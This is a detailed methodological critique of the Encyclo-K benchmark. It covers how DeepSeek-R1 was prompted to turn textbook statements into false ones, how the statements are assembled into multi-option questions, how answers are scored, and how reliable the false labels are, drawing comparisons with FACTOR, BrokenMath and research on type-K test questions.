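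1. Identify the core concepts of the true statement and the best places to introduce an error.
2. Choose a strategy for the error. The prompt names six but allows others.
3. Write the false statement in the tone and structure of the original, with enough correct information to make it more deceptive.

The false statement must also use accurate academic terms, have no obvious contradictions, and match the original in style and language. Its error must reveal a specific weak point in students' understanding, and even outstanding students should have to think carefully to find it.

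None of these standards in the printed prompt requires the new statement to be false, although elsewhere in the paper Liang and colleagues put "Definitive Error" first among the considerations behind the prompt and explain that errors should be explicit and "without controversy". They do instruct the model to produce an "incorrect version", but a statement that accidentally stayed true could still be professional, coherent and consistent with the original.

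DeepSeek-R1 returns the new statement together with a reason, which names the type of error and the knowledge it tests. A statement may contain a dozen claims, and the reason helps a checker find the one that was supposed to become false. The reason is weaker evidence that the claim is now false, because the same model wrote both the statement and the reason, and a mistake about the subject will probably appear in both.

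The prompt also gives the model no way to decline to rewrite a passage. Some passages have no good false version, or none that a model can write without seeing the rest of the chapter. Yet the collection has almost as many false statements as true ones, and the only filter Liang and colleagues describe removed outputs that were too short.

### Six kinds of error

Liang and colleagues name the six strategies but do not define them. The definitions here follow the ordinary meaning of the names, and the examples are invented.

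| Strategy | What the model does | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept substitution | Swaps a term for a related one | Mitosis produces two genetically identical cells. | Meiosis produces two genetically identical cells. |
| Causal inversion | Exchanges cause and effect | At high altitude, low air pressure lowers the boiling point of water. | At high altitude, the low boiling point of water lowers the air pressure. |
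| Detail alteration | Changes a number, name or other particular | Sunlight takes about 8 minutes to reach the Earth. | Sunlight takes about 18 minutes to reach the Earth. |
| Displacement in time | Moves an event or reorders a sequence | William Caxton set up a printing press in England before the Reformation. | William Caxton set up a printing press in England after the Reformation. |
| Logical gap | Skips a step or draws a conclusion that does not follow | Every square is a rectangle, so a shape that is not a rectangle cannot be a square. | Every square is a rectangle, so a shape that is not a square cannot be a rectangle. |
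| Change of scope | Makes a claim broader or narrower | Some bacteria cause disease. | All bacteria cause disease. |

The categories overlap. Moving Caxton's press to the wrong side of the Reformation also alters a detail, and the error about squares could count as a change of scope. This matters little for writing the statements, but it would make a count of the strategies hard to interpret, and Liang and colleagues do not give one.

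### The inverse-matrix example

The only complete pair in the paper starts from "Inverse Matrix", the passage whose missing condition came up earlier. It solves Ax = b for x, where A is a known matrix and b a known list of numbers. DeepSeek-R1 copied the opening sentences word for word, including the definition of the inverse, A⁻¹. It changed only the three lines of working, in which Iₙ is the identity matrix:

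| Step | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the inverse | A⁻¹Ax = A⁻¹b | A⁻¹Ax = b |
| Replace A⁻¹A with Iₙ | Iₙx = A⁻¹b | Iₙx = b |
| Simplify | x = A⁻¹b | x = b |

If A is 2 and b is 6, the equation is 2x = 6. Multiplying both sides by ½, the inverse of 2, gives x = 3. The false version multiplies only the left side and gets x = 6, which doesn't solve the equation because 2 × 6 is 12. The conclusion x = b holds only when multiplying b by A leaves b unchanged, for example when A is the identity matrix, so it is definitely false as a general method.

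A reader needs to know only a rule from school algebra to notice the error: an operation applied to one side of an equation must also be applied to the other. Someone who has never heard of an inverse matrix can also find it by substituting x = b into Ax = b. This gives Ab = b, which would mean that A never affects the answer.

The example works as a false statement but is not especially deceptive, because an outstanding student of linear algebra would quickly see the problem with a method that always returns the number it started with. The model did well to carry the error through all three lines. If it had altered the first line and kept x = A⁻¹b at the end, the passage would have had a faulty step and a correct conclusion, and a reader who checked only the conclusion would have accepted it.

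DeepSeek-R1 classified the change as "Detail Alteration" and correctly explained that the inverse has to be applied to both sides. The label "Logical gap" would have fitted at least as well.

### Deceptive or definitely false?

The closer an altered statement is to the truth, the more deceptive it is, but also the more likely it is to be true. For example, changing the figure in "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" to 60 °C makes the statement certainly false, but few people would be fooled. Changing it to 99 °C would fool more people, but water at sea level does boil at 99 °C on a day with low air pressure.

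Even a small edit is sure to produce a false statement if the result contradicts a true original. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered competition problems to see whether models would try to prove false theorems. In one problem, the original task is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, meaning a solution that is not an ordinary real number. The altered task is to prove that it has *no* nonreal root. The two versions contradict each other, so if the original theorem is true, the new one has to be false, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about polynomials.

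If an altered statement contradicts the original, it is false as long as the textbook is right. Otherwise, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether it is false. Encyclo-K's prompt does not distinguish between these two kinds of alteration.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, uses a stricter prompt for a similar task with theorems from research papers. The altered theorem must be "false purely in light of the original statement" while being as plausible as possible. The prompt also rules out some of the safest alterations as poor test items, such as merely denying that two things are equivalent or giving a different value for a quantity. Few alterations meet these requirements, and the prompt allows for many papers yielding no usable item. That seems more realistic than expecting a false version of nearly every passage in 62 textbooks.

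Petrov and colleagues also relied on a person. They gave GPT-5-mini each problem with its solution and asked for a version that was subtly but demonstrably false. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, who saw the solutions, then reviewed every result, improving some and discarding others, which left 501 problems from an initial collection of more than 600. Another member of the team reviewed 100 of these and found three doubtful ones that the medallist had let through. Two were almost trivially easy to recognize as false, and one might have been true.

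Making a true statement false is probably harder when the material is more advanced. In *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how faithfully models translate mathematical reasoning into formal language, three models judged whether alterations to correct solutions had made them wrong. All three found more failed alterations in difficult datasets than in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. This pattern is only suggestive, because the judges may have made more mistakes on the hard problems. Encyclo-K is closer in level to the difficult datasets, since it uses university and graduate textbooks.

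### Which strategies are riskiest?

Changing a statement's scope carries the most risk of leaving it true, especially when the model narrows the claim. For example, all mammals have lungs, so "All land mammals have lungs" is also true. To make the narrower statement false, the model has to add a word like "only", as in "Only land mammals have lungs".

Broadening a claim is safer when the original contains a word like "some" than when the model deletes a condition. Suppose a textbook states that Ax = b has the solution x = A⁻¹b if A has an inverse, and DeepSeek-R1 removes the "if" clause. The result would be labeled "false", but it would mean almost the same thing as "Inverse Matrix", which lost its condition when it was taken from the textbook and is labeled "true". A model taking the test cannot distinguish a condition that DeepSeek-R1 removed from one that was lost without anyone noticing.

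A logical gap can make an argument invalid without making any claim in it false. "Whales have lungs, so they are mammals" is bad reasoning, because birds also have lungs, but both claims about whales are true. Some readers will mark the sentence false because the conclusion doesn't follow, and others will mark it true because the facts are right. The error about squares avoids this problem because its conclusion is also false.

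Causal inversion works well when causation runs in only one direction, as with air pressure and boiling water. In medicine and the social sciences it often runs both ways, as with poverty and illness. An economics textbook may discuss only one direction in a chapter, and a model that reverses it can produce a statement that another chapter supports.

Concept substitution can fail when more than one term fits the sentence. Replacing "mitosis" with "meiosis" makes a sentence about producing identical cells false, because the two processes differ on that point. Replacing one symptom of a disease with another may leave the sentence true, because most diseases have several symptoms.

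Altering a detail and shifting an event in time are usually the safest ways to make a true statement false, because a quantity normally has one correct value and an event has one date. They fail mainly when the original statement is vague. For example, if a textbook dates the start of the Renaissance to the 14th century, changing this to the 15th produces a statement that is debatable at worst, and some historians would prefer it.

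This ranking is based on how each kind of change works. A count of actual errors might give a different ranking, because a model can use a risky strategy carefully or get a date wrong in a way that doesn't matter. But Liang and colleagues let DeepSeek-R1 choose the strategy and ask it to prefer whatever would deceive a strong student, which probably favours a missing condition over a wrong date.

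### How FACTOR checks its alterations

Muhlgay and colleagues dealt with the same problem in 2023, with a much weaker model. For their benchmark, FACTOR, they took one sentence from each document and had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, write false alternatives to it. They illustrate the five types of error they used with a sentence saying that a man named Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, after finishing his term as the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands.

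| Error type | What changes | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A person, place or thing | He became the Queen's Representative instead. |
| Predicate | The action | He declined the position of Chief Justice. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | He became Chief Justice in 1987. |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "He" becomes "she". |
| Link | How two events connect | He became Chief Justice before finishing his term. |

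Muhlgay and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each type of error and applied them only to suitable sentences. For example, they didn't use the coreference prompt on sentences without a pronoun. InstructGPT had to state its edit before writing the new sentence, which encouraged minimal changes.

Muhlgay and colleagues then added a step that Encyclo-K lacks. They used another model, trained to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, to compare every altered sentence with the original in its context, and kept only those with a contradiction probability above 0.6. For pronoun changes, this threshold would have removed 87.5% of the sentences, so they lowered it to 0.3, which still removed 75%. They also removed sentences that read much less naturally than the original.

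In a manual check of 954 of the surviving sentences, between 97.5% and 98.3% were false, depending on whether the text came from Wikipedia, news or expert answers. Only 84% to 87% were self-consistent. For example, if a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2017, changing 2017 to 2009 makes the sentence false, but a reader can reject it without knowing anything about the couple because the divorce would come before the marriage.

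These are good results for a 2023 model, and newer models should do better. But the results don't transfer directly to Encyclo-K, because the figures describe what was left after filtering, each edit affected a single sentence, and none of FACTOR's five error types corresponds to a logical gap or a change of scope.

Even a worked example in FACTOR's instructions fails to contradict the original sentence. The original credits one of the remixes of Madonna's song "Sorry" to the Pet Shop Boys, and the altered version credits one to Depeche Mode. Since the song had numerous remixes, both sentences could be true. The altered one may well be false, but a reader would have to look it up.

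### Altering one link at a time

*Programming with Data* reduces the problem by first having a model split textbook material into single links, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the diaphragm contracts to increase thoracic volume". To produce a false statement, the model must then change the relation, add a misconception or invert the fact. It must also state the correct fact, whereas Encyclo-K's prompt requires only the type of error and the knowledge tested.

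Working with a single link makes a clean contradiction easier. There is only one claim to change, and if contracting the diaphragm increases the volume of the chest, it cannot also decrease it. (The resulting statements serve as training material for models, not as test questions.)

The same project makes distractors for its test questions by altering whole chains of reasoning. A program can replace a concept with a neighbouring one, reverse a relation, for example from "promotes" to "inhibits", or cut the chain off before its conclusion. The recommended traps include missing preconditions and overgeneralisation, which both change the scope of a statement.

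An altered statement that stops halfway through an explanation may still be true. This is less of a problem in an ordinary multiple-choice question, where the reader can compare it with the complete answer and see that it is worse. An Encyclo-K statement has to be false by itself, because the true statement it came from may not be in the same question.

### What models do before they write a wrong answer

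Liang and colleagues do not discuss the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before each false statement. The closest evidence comes from a study of school mathematics, *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, by Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026). They asked two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, to write three distractors (wrong answer choices) for each of 429 questions. They then studied 240 traces, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

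They sorted the content of the traces into eight activities: interpreting the task, finding or recalling the correct answer, describing a possible error, working through that error, stating a wrong answer, judging whether students would choose it, selecting the final set, and reconsidering an earlier choice. GPT-4.1 did most of the sorting, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 32 traces.

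The models nearly always solved the problem correctly before writing a false answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote out a full solution first in 92.5% of its traces and GLM-4.7 in 97.8%. In about three quarters of those cases, the model then departed from the solution at a specific step. For example, a student who forgets to invert the divisor when dividing 1/3 by 1/2 gets 1/6 instead of 2/3. Superficial changes, such as flipping the sign of the correct answer, made up about 3%. The false inverse-matrix statement also comes from a correct method with an error at one step.

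Writing out the reasoning also made DeepSeek-V3.2 less likely to write "wrong" answers that were right, a mistake that matters for Encyclo-K. When the model answered directly, a set of three "wrong" answers included an average of 0.39 right ones. With reasoning, the average fell to 0.02. This is a strong argument for using a reasoning model, at least in mathematics, where the model can work out the right answer and compare the "wrong" ones with it. The model has no equally simple way to check whether an altered paragraph about contract law is still true.

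To find out where the models fail, Zengaffinen and colleagues measured how many of the distractors written by human experts a model also produced. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched 52% of them. Telling it to follow a detailed procedure raised this to 55%, which was not a significant improvement. The model was good at imitating a given error, though. When the researchers described a mistake and asked for the answer a student would get, its answer was consistent with the description 92% of the time.

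Telling the model the correct answer raised the match to 56%. Zengaffinen and colleagues count this as significant and conclude that the models sometimes fail because they do not find the correct solution. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because the detailed procedure gave 55%.

Their other explanation is poor selection. In 30 problems with a low match, the model had considered and then discarded about one usable wrong answer per problem. It had plenty to choose from, since in a smaller sample it went through an average of 12.6 possible student solutions before settling on three distractors. (A low match doesn't always mean a bad distractor, because there are more plausible mistakes than the three an expert wrote down.)

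Encyclo-K makes DeepSeek-R1's task easier by giving it the true statement. But the model still has to choose among many possible alterations, and the quality standards steer it towards the most deceptive. It may reject a change that plainly contradicts the book in favor of a subtler one that does not contradict it. Liang and colleagues could make this less likely by requiring in the prompt that the new statement and the original cannot both be true.

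## How are statements combined into questions, and what does the format measure?

Once every statement has a label, a program can write the questions. Liang and colleagues' program takes each set of eight to ten statements and offers four to eight options, each containing two to four of the statements. It words the question using one of 13 templates, such as "Which of the following statements are", completed with one of ten words for "correct" or one of ten for "incorrect". Changing the random seed produces a new test. The questions average about 3,100 tokens, and the longest has over 16,000.

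Liang and colleagues are right that combining the labels adds no risk of error, but the wording does, so accurate labels are not enough to guarantee good questions, as they claim. Their words for "correct" include "precise" and "exact", and their words for "incorrect" include "imprecise". "Pi is about 3" is true but imprecise, so a careful reader could give different answers depending on which word the program chose.

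They also don't say whether the program keeps a false statement out of a question that contains the true statement it came from. If the program draws nine statements at random from the roughly 700 in one subfield, about 5% of questions will contain such a pair. A reader who sees both statements can find the altered words and knows that exactly one of them is true.

The grading is automatic too. Models must end their response with "Answer:" and a letter. A second program looks for the letter on the last line, then in the whole response, and then for text that matches one of the options. If it finds nothing, it records a "miss", which counts as wrong. The program also accepts letters standing alone, so if a response lacks the required ending but mentions a matrix called A, the program could mistake the matrix's name for the answer.

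### Does the right option list every match?

Suppose a question asks for the true statements, and i, ii and v are true. The right option could be the full set, "i, ii, v". It could also be a subset such as "i, v", as long as every other option contains a false statement. Liang and colleagues do not state which rule their program follows. The guide to their public repository covers the data and the scripts for running and scoring models but does not mention a script that assembles questions.

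The right option is probably always the full set of matching statements, but the description by Liang and colleagues does not settle this. Four of the 13 templates ask for "all" the matching statements, so a model that found three could reasonably reject an option with only two of them. But if the right option is always the full set, every question must have only two to four matching statements. Drawing eight to ten statements at random from an evenly divided collection would give that number only about half the time, so the program would have to control the mix. Liang and colleagues describe the sampling as random and do not mention controlling it. Anyone could check by comparing the right options in the released questions with the statements' labels.

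### What is a guess worth?

The chance level falls from 25% with four options to 12.5% with eight. If the five possible option counts are equally common, the chance level for the whole test is:

(1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) / 5 ≈ 17.7%

The published counts of right answers by position are close to what we would expect if each number of options per question were equally common and right answers were placed at random. Option A is right in 880 questions and option H in 130, compared with expected counts of about 891 and 126. Option C is right most often, in 913 questions, so a program that always answered C would score 18.1%.

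A model that knows nothing should score about 17.7%, but 15 of the 58 results in Liang and colleagues' main table are below that, and a sixteenth is 17.75%. The lowest is 9.71%, for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta. Lack of knowledge alone does not explain a score that low, and unreadable answers are probably part of the reason. A model that guessed at random and gave an unreadable answer 45% of the time would score 9.7%.

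The results by discipline also suggest that the smallest models had trouble with the format. In philosophy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered one question out of 61 correctly, where guessing would get about 11. Its four worst disciplines are philosophy, economics, management and literature, the four with the largest shares of Chinese text. It may have failed to give readable answers to the Chinese questions. The scoring script reports a miss rate for each model, but the table gives only accuracy, so readers cannot tell unreadable answers from wrong ones.

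The range that Liang and colleagues report for chat models, from 9.71% to 50.40%, therefore overstates how much the models differ in knowledge, because differences near the bottom are weak evidence about knowledge. For example, Qwen3-0.6B scored 16.04% when it reasoned before answering and 15.32% when it did not. Liang and colleagues start from this pair to argue that reasoning helps larger models more. But both scores are below chance, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning helped the small model.

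### How many statements does a model have to judge?

Liang and colleagues say that each question requires "joint comprehension" of its statements. In their example, a model must identify which of eight statements from a deep learning textbook are accurate, on topics from inverse matrices (I) to Bayes' rule (VIII). They print only the statements' titles, but the seven answer options are enough to work out how much knowledge the question requires.

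Assume that the right option is the full set of true statements. If statement I is false, the answer must be A, because every other option includes I, so the other seven statements don't matter. The table shows what happens when a reader judges the statements in order, always correctly, and skips any that can't distinguish between the remaining options.

| Right option | Statements in it | Statements the reader has to judge | Number |
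|---|---|---|---|
| A | IV, V, VIII | I | 1 |
| B | I, II, III | I, II, III | 3 |
| C | I, II, VIII | I, II, III, V | 4 |
| D | I, III, VII | I, II, III, VI | 4 |
| E | I, III, VI | I, II, III, VI | 4 |
| F | I, II, V, VI | I, II, III, V | 4 |
| G | I, IV | I, II, III | 3 |

Judging one to four of the eight statements is enough to answer the question. A reader who starts with statement II and chooses the next one well never needs to judge more than three. Some statements can give the answer on their own. For example, someone who is sure that the statement about diagonal matrices (VII) is true can choose D without knowing anything about Gibbs sampling.

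If the right option doesn't have to be the full set, the saving is less certain but still large. Only one option can then consist entirely of true statements, so a reader who tries the right one first can stop after judging its two to four statements.

A model may still judge all eight statements, and the prompt asks it to "carefully analyze each statement and option". Judging them all can expose a mistake, a check that judging a single statement doesn't provide. If the eight judgements fit none of the options, at least one judgement must be wrong, and the model can reconsider the one it was least sure of.

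### What teachers learned from the same format

Educators call this format complex multiple choice. In its best-known version, type K, a question has four statements and offers five of the sixteen possible combinations as answers. *Exploring how complex multiple-choice questions could contribute to inequity in introductory physics* (Young, Mills and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the research on it, including a 1993 review by Mark Albanese.

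Albanese found that the options can give students clues, because a short list leaves out most of the possible combinations of responses. In Young and colleagues' physics example, a student who knows that response 2 is wrong can eliminate three of the five options. Both remaining options include response 1, so the student doesn't need to know whether it is right. Clues like this can help weaker students do better than they would on an ordinary question.

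Complex questions are nevertheless usually harder than ordinary ones. Young and colleagues also cite a 1996 guide by Berk for the finding that complex questions are less reliable, meaning they measure the same students less consistently. Haladyna (1990), in *Advances in Item Design*, adds that they usually separate strong students from weak ones less well, and notes that the US National Board of Medical Examiners stopped using them. The second rule in *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines/Rules/Suggestions/Advice*, a list that Haladyna and Downing compiled from 46 textbooks in 1989, is "Avoid the complex multiple-choice (Type K) format."

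Asking for the "incorrect" statements is another practice that test writers discourage. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists negative wording and type K options, both of which Encyclo-K uses, among the flaws that can make a question harder than intended and keep prepared students from showing what they know.

Young and colleagues' own data come from a practice website for a physics course at the University of Michigan. They compared 44 complex questions with 907 others, using more than 72,000 first attempts by 1,685 students. Students got 44.1% of the complex questions right and 51.9% of the others. Part of the gap came from content, since all the complex questions tested concepts while many of the others asked for a calculation. The gap was 4.8 points when the complex questions were compared with a sample of ordinary questions about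 concepts.

The complex questions were harder but no better at picking out the best students. A student who answered a complex question correctly had a 61.8% chance of earning an A in the course, compared with 60.2% for other questions, a difference small enough to be luck. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two groups of questions covered different material and students were only practising. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a harder format gives better information about ability.

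Reliability is less of a concern for Encyclo-K than for a classroom exam. A student may answer only a few dozen questions, while each model answers 5,038, which keeps the random error in its overall score to about 1.4 points either way. Asking more questions does not average out the clues, because most questions will have some.

### Harder scoring or harder thinking?

Liang and colleagues also had models judge statements one at a time, to test whether combining them makes the task harder. DeepSeek-R1 judged 69.28% of single statements correctly but answered only 48.99% of the full questions correctly. The researchers attribute the 20-point drop to the "significant cognitive complexity" of the full questions, which require a model to keep track of several pieces of knowledge, spot subtle errors and combine its judgements.

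But the two scores are on different scales. Guessing scores 50% on a true/false judgement and 17.7% on a full question. A model can judge most of a question's statements correctly and still get no credit because it chooses the wrong option. The score would therefore fall even if the model judged each statement as accurately within a question as it does alone.

In the seven-option example, a program could judge each of the eight statements separately, with the same chance of being right each time, and then pick the option that agrees best with its judgements, guessing if options tie. If the right option is the full set and each option is equally likely to be right, the program's score can be calculated from its accuracy on single statements.

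| Model | Single statements | Expected on the seven-option example | Actual, full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.3% | 43% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.9% | 39% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 59.1% | 26% | 25.3% |

The scoring alone can produce falls about as large as those Liang and colleagues report. DeepSeek-R1 did better than the imaginary program, perhaps because it gave less weight to its doubtful judgements.

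This comparison is rough, partly because real errors are not independent or equally likely for every statement. The example also has seven options, while the average question has six, so the expected scores for the full test should be somewhat higher. That would leave a few points that the two Qwen models could have lost because the questions require harder thinking, such as keeping track of a long text. But the figures give little support to the idea that most of the fall comes from having to understand the statements together.

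The options make the task considerably easier. Without them, a model would have to label every statement correctly, and its accuracy would fall much further. A model that labels 69.28% of statements correctly would get all nine in a question right only about 4% of the time, if its judgements were independent.

When Liang and colleagues averaged DeepSeek-R1's true/false accuracy within each question and then across questions, it was 64.50% instead of 69.28%. This gap is hard to explain, because the 5,038 questions have room for about 45,000 statements, slightly more than the whole collection, so a random selection should give almost the same average. One explanation is that the questions may contain more of the statements that the model finds hard. For example, a model that recognised 84% of true statements and 55% of false ones would average about 69.5% on an even mix but 64.7% if two thirds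 of the statements were false. Another is that the model may have judged the statements in a different setting, such as all together in one prompt. Only the second explanation would be evidence that combining statements makes them harder to judge.

The choice of scoring rule can greatly affect the results. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* applied 41 scoring methods to the same dental students' answers, and the results ranged from 0.02 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

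Encyclo-K's rule also discards partial knowledge. A model that rules out five of the six wrong options and then picks the wrong one of the last two gets zero, the same as a model that answers wrongly without ruling out any. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes a prompt for an alternative, in which a model gets a point for each wrong option it eliminates but nothing if it eliminates the right one. Under that rule, the first model could stop with two options left and score five points.

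A simpler format, which educators call multiple true-false, asks for a true or false answer to every statement. Haladyna recommends it over type K. A possible reason, suggested by *Supporting comprehension*, is that multiple choice may only require recognising the best option, while true/false questions may require a closer look at each statement. A program can grade nine labels as easily as one letter, and the same 5,038 questions would yield about 45,000 answers. Guessing would get half the statements right on average, but the test could be made harder by giving credit only when all nine labels are right, which a guesser would manage about once in 500 questions.

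Studies of students have found different results about which format gives higher scores. Young and colleagues cite a physics study in which students did worse when they had to judge every statement. About a third of them gave a combination that the original question had not offered, which suggests that the original options had kept their mistakes from showing. Scores rose after a similar change in an anatomy study. The results may differ because of whether the researchers gave credit for each statement or only for a whole question.

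### What happens with more options?

Liang and colleagues also varied the number of options from four to ten. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 64.08% to 44.85%, Qwen3-32B's from 49.71% to 29.51%, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's from 34.56% to 14.95%.

Part of this drop comes from guessing, since the chance level falls from 25% to 10%. If DeepSeek-R1 either knew the answer or guessed blindly, it would have to know 52% of the answers to get its score with four options and 39% to get its score with ten. The remaining 13-point gap need not mean that the model reasons worse when the list is longer, because a longer list requires more correct judgements even if each one is just as easy. Two true/false judgements can be enough to separate four options, while separating ten can take at least four.

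The gap between models hardly widens as options are added, although Liang and colleagues cite a widening gap to conclude that stronger models have "more robust" reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 leads Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by 29.5 points with four options and 29.9 with ten, and all three models lose between 19 and 21 points when the options increase from four to ten.

### Does the position of the right option matter?

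Language models sometimes favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Liang and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy across the positions of the right answer, and report "no significant position bias". Their figures for the first four positions show otherwise:

| Model | Right answer is A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.11% | 59.98% | 62.54% | 62.56% |
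| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.36% | 55.30% | 51.92% | 46.72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.41% | 42.19% | 42.06% | 44.91% |

Qwen3-32B was right 23.41% of the time when the answer was A and 44.91% when it was D. With more than 870 questions in each position, random variation would typically produce a difference of about two points, not 21. The number of options can't explain the difference either, because every question has at least four. (It does affect positions E to H, which exist only in questions with longer lists.)

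The other two models also did worst on A among these four positions, though DeepSeek-R1 did almost as badly on D. The models may be less likely to choose the first option, or the program may build that option differently from the rest. Counting how often each model chose each letter would help distinguish between these explanations, but Liang and colleagues report only how often each model was right.

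If Qwen3-32B had done as well on questions whose answer is A as on those whose answer is B, C or D, its overall accuracy would have been about 40.7% instead of 37.3%. Testing each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, would show how much of a model's score depends on position. This would require more computing time but no new statements or labels.

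## Are the machine-written false statements really false?

Half of Encyclo-K's statements (21,494) are labeled false only because DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to make them false. Liang and colleagues reviewed 200 of them. Label errors, meaning labels that do not match the facts, do the most harm to models that are accurate enough on the subject to contradict them.

### Four ways an alteration can go wrong

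These invented pairs show four ways a model can fail to turn a true statement into a properly labelled and explained false one.

| What goes wrong | Statement in the book | Altered statement |
|---|---|---|
| It is still true | Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. | Five colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. |
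| It is true under another convention | The natural numbers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. | The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. |
| The change is too slight to count as an error | Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high. | Mount Everest is 8,848 metres high. |
| It is false, but not for the recorded reason | The right ventricle pumps blood to the lungs. | The left ventricle pumps blood to the lungs. (Recorded reason: "The left atrium does this.") |

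If four colours are enough for a map, five are too. But someone who compares the two statements could easily think the second is false because the number is different.

Textbooks disagree about whether 0 is a natural number, so the label on that statement depends on a book that the tested model isn't given. China and Nepal announced a height of 8,848.86 metres for Everest in 2020. The altered figure is less than a metre off, so whether it is "correct" depends on how strict the reader is. Some of Encyclo-K's questions ask which statements are "exact", which makes the ambiguity worse.

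The statement about the heart is labeled correctly, because the left ventricle pumps blood to the rest of the body. But the reason recorded with it is wrong and would mislead anyone who used it to check the statement.

BrokenMath, the set of altered competition problems, has real examples of the first two failures. An expert reviewed every altered theorem, but after the release three of the 504 turned out to be true or not provably false. Petrov and colleagues removed them and explained the errors. In a problem from the All-Russian Olympiad, the alteration only reworded the original. In one from a competition held during US olympiad training, it weakened a bound, as in the example with five colours. The third, from China, was about a game, and the altered claim is trivially true under one reading of the rule for ending the game.

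Petrov and colleagues consider the reviewing task relatively simple, because in most cases comparing an altered theorem with the original directly reveals a contradiction. The three statements they removed are examples of what a reviewer can miss when an altered theorem doesn't contradict the original.

### What can a review of 200 statements show?

Liang and colleagues drew 200 false statements at random and reviewed them by hand. In five, the recorded reason did not match the actual error. The reviewers still judged all 200 false, so Liang and colleagues left the collection as it was. The paper does not report who the reviewers were, what they knew about the subjects, or whether they could see the original statements.

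The reviewers found no label errors in 200 statements, but the full collection of 21,494 could still contain some. If a share p of the collection is really true, and the reviewers would recognise every such statement, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 200 is (1 − p)^200. This chance is about 5% when p is 1.5%, and lower when p is higher. The 95% upper bound on the share of label errors is therefore about 1.5%, or about 320 statements in the whole collection.

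The bound for questions is higher because each question contains several false statements. With nine statements, about half of them false, an average question has 4.5. The chance that at least one has the wrong label is then at most:

1 − 0.985^4.5 ≈ 6.6%

These are good results if the reviewers could recognise a label error when they saw one. That is a big assumption for passages of about 250 words, in two languages, from 62 university and graduate textbooks. The upper bound rises quickly if they missed some:

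| Share of label errors the reviewers would notice | Upper bound for false statements | Upper bound for questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5% | 6.6% |
| Half | 3% | 13% |
| One in five | 7.5% | 30% |
| One in ten | 15% | 52% |

It is hard to say which row is closest. A reviewer who knows the subject would probably catch most statements that are plainly still true, but one who doesn't would have little reason to question the label, since the statement differs from the book and comes with a professional-sounding explanation of why it is wrong. The example with five colours would probably pass review.

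The five mismatched reasons are some evidence that the reviewers read carefully. But the reviewers could have found the mismatches by comparing each reason with the changed words, without knowing whether the new words were true. The mismatches also suggest that DeepSeek-R1 misdescribed its own error in about one statement in 40. Those statements may still be false, either because the model changed more than one thing or because the reason only named the wrong type of error.

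The sample is also too small to estimate error rates for individual subjects precisely. A random 200 statements would include about 29 on medicine, eight on law and two on philosophy. Finding no errors in 29 statements is compatible with an error rate of up to 10%, and finding none in eight with up to 31%. Even with perfect reviewers, the result would mainly support a low average error rate across the collection, and one textbook could still have many more label errors than the rest.

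### When does a label error change the right answer?

A question can contain a label error and still have the right answer key. This can happen in the seven-option question about linear algebra and probability. Suppose the right option should list every true statement, and the program has recorded B (I, II, III) as the answer.

If statement VIII is labelled "false" but is really true, an expert will find four true statements: I, II, III and VIII. No option lists all four. B (I, II, III) and C (I, II, VIII) each leave out one, so the expert can only guess which option the program recorded as the answer.

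If IV is the mislabelled statement instead, the expert again finds four true statements, and no option lists all four. But only B and G (I, IV) contain no false statements. B leaves out one true statement and G leaves out two, so B is still the best answer and the expert scores the point.

Any of the seven options could be the recorded answer, and each leaves four to six statements labelled "false", so a single label error can occur in 35 ways. In eight of these, another option ties with the recorded answer, which remains the best in the other 27. If the question had asked for the inaccurate statements, a single label error would create a tie in 5 of 21 cases. So in this example, a little under a quarter of label errors affect the answer, whichever way the question is asked.

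If that is typical, a label error rate of 1.5% would create ties in about 1.5% of questions, and an expert who guessed each time would lose less than one percentage point. At 3%, the loss would be about 1.5 points. A real model might lose more if it did worse than guessing when no option fitted its judgements. It might also lose nothing if it wrongly judged the mislabelled statement to be false, since its judgement would then match the label.

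The options therefore give some protection against label errors, for the same reason that they let a model answer without judging every statement. But when a model judges statements one at a time, every correct judgement of a mislabelled statement counts as a mistake.

### Why does DeepSeek-R1 miss errors that it wrote itself?

DeepSeek-R1 judged 69.28% of single statements correctly, so it disagreed with the label about 13,200 times. This is surprising because it wrote half of the statements. One possible explanation is that many of the "false" statements it accepted are true.

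Label errors at the rate found in the review can't explain DeepSeek-R1's 13,200 disagreements with the labels. Even if 320 statements labeled false were true and DeepSeek-R1 had accepted all of them, correcting their labels would raise its accuracy only to 70.0%. If the reviewers had missed half of the label errors, the figure would be 70.8%. To explain all the disagreements, 61% of the statements labeled false would have to be true, and even careless reviewers would have noticed that many errors.

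A better explanation is that writing an error is easier than finding one. To write a false statement, DeepSeek-R1 only had to change the true one it was given. In the test, it was given a long passage that might contain no error, and it had to rely on its training to check the passage.

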